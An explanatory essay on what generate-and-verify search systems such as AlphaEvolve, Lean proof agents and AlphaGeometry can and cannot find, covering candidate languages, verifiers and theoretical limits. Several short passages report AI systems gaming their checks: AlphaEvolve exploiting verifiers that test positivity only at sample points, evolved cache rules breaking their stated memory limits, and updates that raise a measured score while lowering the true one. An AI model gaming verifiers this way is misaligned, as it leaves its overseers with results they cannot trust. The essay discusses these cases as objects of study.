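# What generate-and-verify systems can and cannot discover

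## How a generate-and-verify system works and where its limits come from

A generate-and-verify system is a computer program that searches for discoveries. It proposes many candidates, checks each one automatically, and uses the results to guide its next proposals. A candidate can be a formula, a proof, an arrangement of spheres or a scheduling rule for a data centre. Computer scientists have built such systems for decades, mostly using random changes to produce new candidates. More recent systems use large language models (LLMs) instead. LLMs write plausible code and proofs very quickly. Many of these are wrong, which is tolerable as long as a machine can reject the wrong ones.

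*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reported that a generate-and-verify system had settled 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A failed run on one of the other 344 looks much the same whether the system was close to finding a proof or could never have found one. Whether a proof was within reach depends on the notation used to write candidates, what the generator is likely to produce, and what the verifier can recognise.

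### The loop

The generator, today usually an LLM, proposes candidates. It writes each one in a formal notation called the candidate language, which may be Python, a language for proofs or a small grammar of formulas. The verifier is a fixed procedure that accepts or rejects each candidate. Many verifiers also give each candidate a grade, called the score.

In each round, the generator produces a batch of candidates, the verifier checks each one, and the system stores those that pass, usually with their scores. The system then uses the stored candidates to change the next batch. It can give the generator a few of them to improve, which leaves the model unchanged, or it can retrain the model so that outputs like the accepted ones become more probable. The rounds repeat until the system finds a good enough candidate or the budget runs out.

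Storing improved candidates can let a system reach its target with far fewer proposals. Suppose the target is three specific changes away from the starting point, and each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance per proposal. A generator that must make all three at once needs about a billion proposals on average. A system that can find and keep the changes one at a time needs about three thousand, but only if the verifier raises the score for each correct change. If the score improves only when all three are present, the system again needs about a billion.

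### Evolving programs: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a good system to study because mathematicians have written at length about where it worked and where it didn't. It searches among computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution. The user supplies a plain-language description of the problem, a first program (typically a naive one) and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the scoring function (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026).

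*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) gives the central loop in six lines of pseudocode. A controller draws one parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration. It prompts an LLM with these programs, normally including their scores, to improve the parent. The LLM returns an edit, which specifies a passage to find in the parent and its replacement. The controller applies the edit, runs the scoring function on the resulting child program, and adds the child and its results to the database. The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate occasional better ones.

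If the controller always drew the top scorers, the database would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two standard remedies. Island models let several populations develop separately. MAP-Elites, an older evolutionary algorithm, groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best one in each group, so a long, clumsy program with an unusual idea can survive alongside a short one with a higher score.

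*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle to explain why a system would evolve programs when the goal is an object such as a graph. The puzzle is to find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. Ordinary local search adds and removes edges one at a time and keeps whatever helps. AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, searched instead among Python programs that output such objects. The best graph for this puzzle has a short description as code, while the many mediocre graphs on which local search gets stuck may have none. Searching among programs therefore favours orderly objects before any scoring takes place. FunSearch could evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of LLM samples, while AlphaEvolve handles whole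 files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

An LLM call takes far longer than flipping an edge. Georgiev, Terence Tao and their co-authors mostly got around this with "search mode", in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that themselves search. Each program is given the best construction so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best construction it produces in that time. One slow LLM call can therefore start a fast search over millions of constructions. Programs that explore broadly tend to score well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do better later. The final construction often comes from a chain of such programs, which makes the process hard to interpret, though the construction itself can be studied like any other.

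In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve looks for one program that solves a problem at every size. The evaluator runs each program on a range of sizes and combines the results into a score, in the hope that a program that does well on all of them contains a general pattern. In this mode, AlphaEvolve searched for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite space whose coordinates are remainders modulo a prime p. In three dimensions it found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for all primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. The best earlier bound had the same two leading terms, so the improvement is slight. Across all 67 problems in the paper, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several.

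Even a score over many primes covers only finitely many, so showing that the formula holds for all primes requires a proof.

### Searching for proofs: Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs as Lean code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms. Lean's library, mathlib, collects mathematics already written in Lean so that new proofs can build on it. Mathlib includes the theory of the Riemann zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, both of which Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

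A proof assistant is an unusually strict verifier. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, states the usual rule that a solution counts if and only if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof relies on no forbidden axioms. This kind of check works even on very long proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude and runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. No human can read that much code, but the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on it and declared full confidence in the proof a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

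The loop is now used to find proofs. Some systems, including DeepMind's AlphaProof, call the verifier after every step. *NanoProof* (2026) describes this design: the system proposes one step, Lean returns the goals that remain open or an error, and the system uses that result to make its next proposal. Other systems draft whole proofs. The simplest agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues built is an LLM that edits a draft, compiles it in Lean, and uses any error message in its next attempt. Drafts, but not finished proofs, may contain the word "sorry", a placeholder that closes a goal without proving it. If gaps remain when a session ends, the agent adds a note to the draft on what it learned, and the next session starts from there. This agent later also solved all nine of the Erdős problems, though at higher cost on the harder ones.

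Evolutionary search is awkward to apply to proofs because a proof is either complete or not, so the verifier can't show which unfinished drafts are closer to succeeding. For their more elaborate agent, Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper LLM compare unfinished drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ratings only determine which drafts get more work, so bad ones waste some money but can't let a false proof through. When the team looked at the top-rated drafts for problems the agent had failed to solve, they found that many left the entire difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words.

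Lean also verified the Kakeya formula. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a proof from AlphaEvolve's program, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues say the translation was possible only because mathlib already contained everything the proof needed. The four-dimensional case involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, so the mathematicians checked that proof by hand.

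### Retraining the generator

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model itself. The model attempts many problems whose answers a machine can check, the check sets a reward (in the simplest case, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and training makes the rewarded outputs more probable. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes this as a cycle of generate, verify, accumulate and retrain. In round t, the model draws N candidates from its current probability distribution Q_t. The verifier filters them, the accepted ones join those from earlier rounds, and retraining on the whole collection gives the next distribution, Q_{t+1}.

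AlphaEvolve stores its progress in a database of programs that anyone can open and read, and it leaves the LLM unchanged. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the one problem at hand. A retrained model can apply what it learned to new problems, but it can also start to produce a narrower range of outputs, because those that succeeded early crowd out the alternatives.

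Real systems combine these methods. AlphaProof was trained with reinforcement learning, and the strongest agent from Tsoukalas and colleagues calls AlphaProof as a tool inside an evolutionary loop to find Lean proofs.

### From what can be written to what can be found

The expressible set is everything that can be written in the candidate language. It is enormous for Python, which can express practically any procedure a computer can carry out, but may be quite small for a grammar of formulas. The search cannot find anything outside this set, whatever its budget.

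The generator gives each expressible candidate x a probability Q(x) of appearing on one draw. Its support is the set of candidates with a probability above zero. For an LLM, the support often excludes few expressible candidates, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives some tiny probability to every string short enough for it to output. Samplers that cut off the least likely continuations reduce the probability of some candidates to zero.

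The effective support is much smaller and contains only the candidates likely enough to appear within the available budget. In N independent draws, x turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − Q(x))ᴺ. With 10,000 draws, a candidate with a one in ten thousand chance per draw has a 63% chance of turning up, and a candidate with a one in a million chance per draw has about a 1% chance. Both are in the support, but only the first is in the effective support if we set the cut-off at 50%, which is a reasonable convention. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes the same limit for programs, where the LLM implicitly confines the search to the part of program space that its training has made plausible.

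In a system with a store, these probabilities change during the run, so the effective support depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt and the starting program. Georgiev and colleagues brought better constructions into the effective support by adding one fact to the prompt. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, relatives of Kakeya sets, in a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. They then repeated the experiment, telling it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more, but not how to build one. It immediately began to find sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several constructions that left out the full number.

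The last set, the reachable set, contains the candidates that the system can both produce within its budget and accept. The verifier narrows the candidates at this stage, and it can reject good ones. For example, a search program that would find a record construction in 200 seconds gets a poor score if the evaluator stops it after 100.

The expressible set contains the support, which contains the effective support, which contains the reachable set. The set of things the user wants may only partly overlap with these. Some of them may lie outside the reachable set, or even outside the candidate language, and some reachable candidates may be false positives, which the verifier accepts although the user doesn't want them. When a system gets a high score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose, researchers call it reward hacking. Avestimehr and colleagues assume in their model that every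 valid discovery lies somewhere in the candidate space. That is reasonable for a theory of search, but anyone setting up a real search must first make sure it is true.

### A formula for 1, 2, 4, 8

A toy example shows how these problems can occur together. Suppose the intended formula for the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ... is 2ⁿ, with n starting at 0. The system can write only polynomials in n, and the verifier accepts any polynomial that gives the right values at n = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

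The system returns (n³ + 5n + 6)/6. This formula passes the check because it gives the required values 1, 2, 4 and 8 at n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. But the user wanted 2ⁿ, and the formula gives 15 instead of 16 at n = 4 and 176 instead of 1,024 at n = 10.

2ⁿ and the cubic agree at first because 2ⁿ counts all subsets of n objects, and the cubic counts those with at most three objects. These counts are the same up to n = 3. At n = 4, the cubic leaves out only the subset containing all four objects.

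No polynomial could have been right, because repeatedly taking the differences between neighbouring terms of a polynomial sequence eventually leaves only zeros, while the differences of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... are always 1, 2, 4, 8, ... again. The answer was never in the expressible set, and the test could not reveal this.

A fifth test value rejects the cubic, but a polynomial of degree four passes all five tests and gives 31 instead of 32 at n = 5. Each further test adds only one more correct term. If the user instead keeps the original four tests and allows exponentials, the system can write 2ⁿ, but the cubic still passes, and so does the cubic plus any multiple of n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3). Which of these the system returns depends on the generator's bias. The user needs both a language that includes exponentials and a check that covers every n, such as a proof that f(0) = 1 and that f(n + 1) is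 always twice f(n). With that check but only polynomials to choose from, the search would run forever and return nothing, which would be far more informative than returning the cubic.

Checking the first few terms is still a useful filter. Tsoukalas and colleagues had an LLM translate 492 open questions from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences into Lean. Before their agent attempted a conjecture, it had to prove that each formal definition reproduced the sequence's first terms. This check catches gross mistranslations but would miss one that departs from the sequence only later, as the cubic does. The team also reviewed the results by hand.

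The same dilemma arises in engineering. *Vulcan* (2025) reports a search for better cache rules, which decide what a computer should drop from its fast memory when space runs out. When the LLM could write almost any code, several of the evolved rules, including the best performer, used up to 40 bytes of bookkeeping per stored object instead of their stated 16. The researchers then restricted what the LLM could write, so that its code no longer touched the surrounding system directly. This eliminated the violations, but also nearly all the gain. The best rule evolved from "drop whatever has gone unused longest" cut cache misses by 0.05% to 7.76% against a simple baseline, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for the unmodified rule.

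## Deciding whether the target can be found by checking candidates

A generate-and-verify system suits a target when checking a proposed answer takes far less time than finding one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known program can recover them from their product in a feasible time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives other examples: writing code that passes a given set of unit tests, proving a theorem when a proof checker is available, and finding a protein configuration that minimises an energy function. In each case, a program could in principle try every candidate until one passes, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, so the search can take too long.

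Many worthwhile targets can't be checked quickly, such as a drug that is still safe after ten years of use. Even in mathematics, where checking is usually quick, a good example often answers only part of the question.

### Constructions and bounds

In three-dimensional space, a ball can touch 12 others of the same size at once. To check an arrangement that shows this, you only need to compute the distances between the centres. Isaac Newton and David Gregory disagreed in 1694 about whether a thirteenth ball could fit, and mathematicians first proved in 1953 that it can't. Trying a billion arrangements of 13 balls and rejecting them all would not prove this, because an untried arrangement might still work.

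Most of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve involve finding upper or lower bounds on some quantity. An explicit construction gives a bound on one side, but a bound on the other side is a claim about every possible construction. AlphaEvolve only looks for examples, so in many of the problems it could work on just one of the two bounds. This also means that when the score stops improving, only a matching bound from the other side can show whether the system has found the best possible construction or is stuck.

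One of AlphaEvolve's test problems concerns non-negative functions f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. As a mirrored copy of f slides across the original, the area under the product of the two changes. The problem asks for the largest constant C such that the maximum of this area is always at least C times the square of the area under f. Any single f gives an upper bound on C. If f is constant, the maximum is exactly twice the square of the area under f, so C is at most 2. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) lowers the bound to π/2, or about 1.571, which was once conjectured to be the answer. Numerical searches lowered it to 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve then beat that figure with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap LLM. The best lower bound before this work was 1.28. A lower bound has to hold for every f, so no collection of examples could have established it, although other computational methods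 can also help with the lower bound in this problem.

An arbitrary function can't be specified by a finite list of numbers, so problems like this one need a reduction before a search can start. The numerical searches used step functions, which are constant on each of finitely many pieces. If the pieces are equally wide, the peak must occur at one of finitely many positions, and a program can check them all. A step function is still an allowed f, so the upper bound it gives is valid for the original problem, though the search may miss a better function that has no steps. The reduction is riskier when it affects the check itself. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit verifiers that tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points.

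The check must also be more than quick: its score has to show which candidates are closer to a solution. AlphaEvolve did best with smooth scores that small changes could gradually improve. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the team could have counted the touching cylinders, but a near miss would then score no better than a configuration that was far off. A score based on distances worked better and faster.

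### What a search through proofs can settle

A claim about all objects becomes a suitable target again if the candidates are proofs, since a proof is a finite object that a machine can check. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago. A proof is a finite sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a sequence line by line. It can also list every finite sequence of symbols, shortest first, and check each one, so it will eventually prove any statement that has a proof. This search is hopeless in practice because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10⁵¹ strings of length 30, and few interesting proofs are that short.

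The enumeration will never prove a statement that is independent of the axioms, meaning that they imply neither the statement nor its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic has such statements. The best-known natural example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which is independent of the standard axioms of set theory. Adding an independent statement as a new axiom produces a system with independent statements of its own, as Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) stress in a speculative preprint, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*. They also discuss the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is useful. It can't make an improvement whose usefulness is unprovable from its axioms, however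 much computing power it has.

In general, a search also can't report that no proof exists, so its users may waste time waiting for one. Suppose a program could always determine whether a statement has a proof, and we gave it the statement "program X eventually stops". If X stops, the record of its run can be turned into a proof. If X never stops, there is no proof, provided that the axioms prove only true statements of this kind. The program could therefore determine for every X whether it stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this.

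Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no proof exists by reasoning about the axioms from outside. Gödel and Paul Cohen together did this for both the continuum hypothesis and its negation. A system can also search for a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation in parallel, and it will eventually stop unless the statement is independent, meaning that neither proof exists. For some claims, even independence would be informative. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Any counterexample could be checked by simple arithmetic, which would disprove the conjecture. If the conjecture were independent of the usual axioms, no counterexample could exist, so it would be true.

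A similar limit applies when the target is a program that behaves better than the current one. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier that must always stop with a verdict, even though the property it judges depends on what a program does when it may run forever. They prove that no such verifier can accept all improvements and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate that contains the verifier's code. The candidate computes the verdict the verifier would give it, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. Even if the search only has to return one improvement whenever the proposals include one, every such search fails on some stream of proposals. The limit also holds if the verifier can make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time.

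For a verifier that judges single candidates, this result is close to a classical theorem by Henry Rice, as the paper acknowledges. The candidate in the proof has to run the verifier. An arrangement of balls can't do that, so the result matters less for most searches than for systems that propose changes to their own code. Moser and colleagues show that a time limit and a finite number of proposals restore both guarantees, but only for the score measured within the time limit. They also construct a sequence of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one.

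### Levin search and its cost

When candidates can be checked quickly, Levin search offers a guarantee that holds whatever the answer looks like. Leonid Levin published the idea in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two algorithms, either of which might solve a problem quickly. A computer that runs both at half speed needs at most twice as long as the faster one would need alone. Levin search extends this to all programs at once. Because there are infinitely many, they can't get equal shares of the time, so a program of length l bits gets the fraction 2⁻ˡ.

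The search proceeds in phases, each with a time limit T. It runs each program for up to 2⁻ˡ × T steps, where l is the program's length, and checks any output. If nothing passes, it doubles T and starts the next phase. The encoding ensures that the fractions 2⁻ˡ add up to at most 1 across all programs, so a phase takes no more than T steps. If some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the search finds the solution once T reaches 2ˡ × t. Doubling can overshoot this value by a factor of two, and the earlier phases together take fewer steps than the last one, so the total is at most about 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. People usually drop the 4 because the factor 2ˡ matters much more.

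A 100-bit program is only about a dozen characters of text, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If running and checking the program takes a millisecond, the search could take 1.27 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 4 × 10¹⁹ years, about three billion times the age of the universe. A slower check lengthens the search, because checking each candidate uses part of that candidate's share of the computing time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* therefore restricts the method to problems with a fast check.

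*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version in which the shares can follow any probability distribution P, not only one based on length. Program q gets a share P(q), and finding it takes time of roughly t/P(q). A generator that gives the answer a probability of one in a million therefore replaces the factor of 10³⁰ with a factor of 10⁶. At a millisecond per candidate, a million candidates take about 17 minutes. But an LLM might need ten seconds to write each candidate, and that time counts too, so a more realistic figure is 116 days on one machine or under three hours on a thousand.

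One in a million is about 2⁻²⁰, so this generator needs about as many attempts to find a 100-bit answer as random guessing would need to find a 20-bit one. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. This shared information is how much shorter a description of the solution becomes for someone who already has the data. On this account, a speed-up of 2⁸⁰ requires data that contain at least 80 bits of the solution, perhaps as techniques that earlier solutions also used. A prompt can also supply some of these bits, as the hint about Nikodym sets presumably did.

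Levin search gives every 100-bit program at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the running time, while an LLM, though faster, may give an unusual answer a far lower probability, or none at all. Running both at half speed would keep Levin search's guarantee, but a guarantee of success within 10²⁰ years has little practical value.

### Whether a closed loop can produce anything new

If the generator's advantage comes from its training data, it may seem that the loop can only return what someone put into it. There is a short argument for this. Fix the model, the prompt, the verifier and the random seed, so that the whole loop is one deterministic program. Anyone who has this program and the number i can compute the i-th output. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so

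K(i-th output) ≤ K(loop) + about log₂ i + a constant.

A million rounds add only about 20 bits, and a trillion add about 40. This is an instance of a general rule, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c for any deterministic step f. Hegelich and colleagues use this kind of argument to conclude that no fixed architecture can keep adding irreducible information to its own history.

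The inequality is correct, but it rules out very little because K(loop) can be enormous when the loop includes an LLM. A model with a hundred billion 16-bit parameters takes up to 1.6 trillion bits to write down, and almost anything we would call a discovery takes far fewer.

More importantly, Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. Suppose a short program lists all proofs from shortest to longest and stops at the first one that proves a famous conjecture. The program and the conjecture completely describe that proof, so it contains hardly more information than the conjecture. By this measure, proving the conjecture achieves almost nothing, while a page of coin flips adds a bit with every flip. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is otherwise sceptical about self-improving models, but it also accepts that when resources are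 finite, different searches can make different parts of the same information accessible.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of structure and randomness for observers with limited computing time. Among all programs that can predict some data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to record the data using its predictions. The program's length measures the structure that the observer can extract, which they call epiplexity. The expected number of bits measures how random the data looks to that observer. A deterministic step can increase this apparent randomness. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches k random bits into n bits that no efficient program can distinguish from real coin flips, and they prove that this adds nearly n − k bits of apparent randomness for observers restricted to efficient programs.

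For structure, the paper relies more on experiments. The researchers took rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and updated them 48 times by a fixed rule that looks only at a cell and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the output was random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short. Finzi and colleagues also see a short description producing a lot of structure in AlphaZero, which started from the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm and ended up with megabytes of strategy in its weights.

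I would not read epiplexity as a measure of discovery.

The estimates come from the training curves of particular models, and a high value doesn't show that the structure is useful for any given task. But the work does resolve the apparent contradiction by showing that a closed loop can produce results that are new to anyone who lacks the computing time to derive them. Such a loop still can't produce facts that don't follow from its starting point, such as the mass of a particle. For those, the verifier has to use measurements, which contain noise.

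### When the data cannot single out the formula

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) asked when a search can recover the formula that generated a noisy dataset. They generated datasets of 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 points from two formulas in two variables, drawing the inputs at random between −2 and 2 and adding normally distributed noise to the outputs. A program called the Bayesian machine scientist then searched for formulas by changing an operation, adding a term or replacing part of an expression.

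Its score is the description length, which is the information needed to state the formula plus the information needed to state the data once the formula is known. A shorter description length is better. Each operation makes a formula longer to state, by an amount that the team fitted to a collection of real equations, so the formulas that are shortest to state contain no operations. The team counted the true formula as learnable from a dataset only if no formula in the sample had a shorter description length. They knew the true formula and could compute its score directly, so a failure meant that a wrong formula had scored better, not that the program had overlooked the true one.

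For one of the formulas, they generated 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. When the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.6, the true formula always ranked first. Above that, wrong formulas ranked above it on some datasets, and above 2 they did so on virtually all of them. Beyond about 3, most of the formulas in the sample were trivial or very simple, such as a constant. At that noise level, the true formula's better fit no longer made up for its greater length.

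Comparing the true formula with a constant gives an estimate of the threshold. For large datasets it is approximately

s = √( V × N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) ),

where N is the number of data points, V is the variance of the true formula's values over the range of inputs, Δ is how much more complex it is than the constant, and k is its number of parameters. Some other wrong formula may win earlier, so this is an upper bound, but it was close to the transition in the experiments. Quadrupling the data roughly doubles the noise that the search can tolerate.

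The paper says that above the threshold no method can learn the true formula, and *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, the team's account for a general audience, says that no machine scientist ever will. Both statements apply only to a dataset of a given size and to someone with no other information about the formula. The threshold rises without limit as the number of data points, N, grows, so enough data will overcome any finite noise. A physicist who can rule out most rival formulas on theoretical grounds may also succeed where the data alone are not enough. A better generator would not help, because even if it proposed the true formula, the verifier would still score a wrong one higher.

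The threshold matters less to people who only need predictions. Well above it, the formula with the best score still predicted new data about as accurately as the noise allowed, and well below it the true formula did the same. Predictions were clearly worse only near the threshold, especially with small datasets. Neural networks trained for comparison also predicted well at high noise, but at low noise their errors stopped shrinking because they could not interpolate exactly between the data points.

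## Choosing the language in which candidates are written

The Bayesian machine scientist's language could at least express the formula that had generated its data. In other searches, the language can't express the answer. This can happen with restricted languages, such as a small grammar of formulas or a notation for plane geometry. General languages such as Python and Lean exclude very little, but the answer may be so long that the search never reaches it.

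### What AlphaGeometry could state

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. A language model proposes extra points to add to the diagram, and a deduction engine then applies a fixed set of rules until it can derive nothing more. If the goal is among the derived facts, the system has a proof. The problem, the extra points and the derived facts are all written in one small language. In the original 2024 system, this language had nine kinds of statement, which could express that two segments have the same length, two lines are perpendicular or parallel, points lie on one line or one circle, two angles or two ratios of lengths are equal, or an angle or a ratio has a given value.

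Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that these nine kinds of statement covered 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. For AlphaGeometry 2, presented in February 2025, they extended the language to cover 88%. The extended language adds questions such as "find this angle", linear equations between lengths or angles, and eleven kinds of statement about moving objects, for example that one point stays on a fixed circle while another moves. It can also state that two names refer to the same point.

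Allowing two names for one point made a useful style of proof possible. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a certain circle. It can be much easier to construct a point X′ where a meets the circle, and then prove that X′ also lies on b. Two different lines meet only once, so X′ must be X. The old engine could not accept two names for one point, so it could not carry out this argument.

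The extension also made diagrams harder to draw. In the original language, each point was the intersection of at most two lines or circles, so a program could draw the diagram one point at a time. AlphaGeometry 2 also accepts points that must satisfy three or more conditions, and drawing those requires a numerical search for coordinates. The team's program found diagrams within an hour for 43 of the 44 problems expressible in the new language. The language still excludes three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations and problems about an arbitrary number of points.

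The benchmark has 50 problems because the team split some of the original 45 in two. AlphaGeometry's language could state 33 of the 50, and AlphaGeometry solved 27. AlphaGeometry 2, which extended the language, solved 42. Its language model, engine and search were also better, but even a perfect search in the old language could have solved at most 33, so at least nine of its solutions depended on the extension.

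AlphaGeometry 2 could state two further problems but did not solve them. People usually solve these with techniques such as inversion, which turns suitable circles into lines, but the deduction engine has no rules for such techniques. Chervonyi and colleagues say that proofs without them exist in theory but would be longer and need more extra points. InternGeometry, the system in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later solved both, and 44 of the 50 in total. Most of the problems it failed to solve involve calculations that such deduction engines still can't express.

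### Formulas that a grammar leaves out

In symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits some data, the language is often a context-free grammar. Such a grammar is a list of rules for replacing placeholders with symbols or further placeholders until only symbols remain. *Neural-Guided Equation Discovery* (2025) uses these grammars to build in what scientists already know about a problem. A single rule can introduce a whole polynomial.

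Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search*, designed a grammar small enough to search systematically. Its formulas are sums of terms, and each term is a product of factors such as x, a logarithm, an exponential or a sine. Apart from reciprocals, no function may contain another function. The program fits the numerical coefficients separately and skips formulas it recognises as equivalent to earlier ones. It tried up to 200,000 formulas on each benchmark, using noiseless data.

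Several benchmark formulas were outside this grammar. One was xʸ, which equals exp(y ln x) and so needs a logarithm inside an exponential. The best substitute had an error of 0.0004 on the data used for fitting and 0.1 on new data, on a scale where 0 is a perfect fit and a constant scores 1. Another was ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which needs a root inside a logarithm. The substitute for this formula had an error of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the fitted data but 10⁻⁵ on new data. Someone who looked only at the error on the fitted data would have thought the search had found the formula.

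Testing on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. The grammar also can't express the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x for variable x, yet the search returned a formula whose error on new data was 6 × 10⁻⁹, below the team's success threshold of 10⁻⁸. This is probably because the sum is very close to ln x + 0.577 + 1/(2x), which the grammar can express. Such a substitute is fine for prediction, but it's a false positive for anyone who wants the actual rule.

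The restriction also helped on a benchmark whose formula is a sum of five products of variables. The restricted search recovered the formula almost to numerical precision, while a conventional evolutionary search ended with an error of 0.1, even though its freer language also contains the formula. Kammerer and colleagues describe the choice as searching all of a space that omits some formulas or only part of one that contains nearly all of them. With many variables, though, even their restricted space was too large to search completely.

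### What a longer answer costs

A language with 10 symbols has 10¹² strings of length 12. At a millisecond per check, trying them all takes about 32 years. Suppose eight consecutive symbols of the answer form a useful concept, and someone names it with a single new symbol. The language now has 11 symbols, and the answer is 5 symbols long. There are 11⁵ = 161,051 strings of that length, and checking them all takes less than three minutes.

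A name that the answer doesn't use slows the search down, because with 11 symbols instead of 10 there are 11¹² strings of 12 symbols, about three times as many as 10¹². Even useful names help less when there are many others. If the language has 1,000 defined names and the answer is still 5 symbols long, there are 1,010⁵ or about 10¹⁵ strings, a thousand times as many as without the names. In this example, defining names shortens the search only if there are fewer than about 240 of them. A search that tries all symbols equally often therefore can't benefit from a large library. An LLM can, provided it gives most of the probability to the few names that matter for the problem. Some systems also add definitions of their own as they search.

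*All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) gives an extreme case of a language with few symbols and long answers. It replaces all the functions of a scientific calculator with one operation, eml(x, y) = eˣ − ln y, and the number 1. In this language, eˣ is eml(x, 1), and ln x is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). Multiplying x by y takes three symbols in ordinary notation, counting x, y and the multiplication sign, but 17 in the shortest EML form that Odrzywołek found and 41 in the output of his automatic translator. If each input is 1, x or y, there are about 28 million EML expressions with 17 symbols, compared with only 36 three-symbol expressions that use the four basic operations.

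Odrzywołek also tried to recover formulas from data. He chose the inputs throughout an EML tree of fixed depth using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numerical weights to reduce the error. From random starting weights, all runs succeeded at depth 2, about a quarter at depths 3 and 4, fewer than 1% at depth 5, and none of 448 at depth 6. His expression for multiplication has depth 8. Runs that started near the correct weights always succeeded, even at depth 6, so the formulas could be written in the language, but the search almost never got close to them from random weights. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026), a follow-up on variants of the operation, also calls the depth and recovery rates very limited.

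Odrzywołek faced this problem himself when showing that his operation was sufficient, because a direct search for every calculator function in pure EML form was infeasible. So whenever his program found an expression for one function, he added that function to the language for the next search. This kept the expressions in each search to at most nine symbols.

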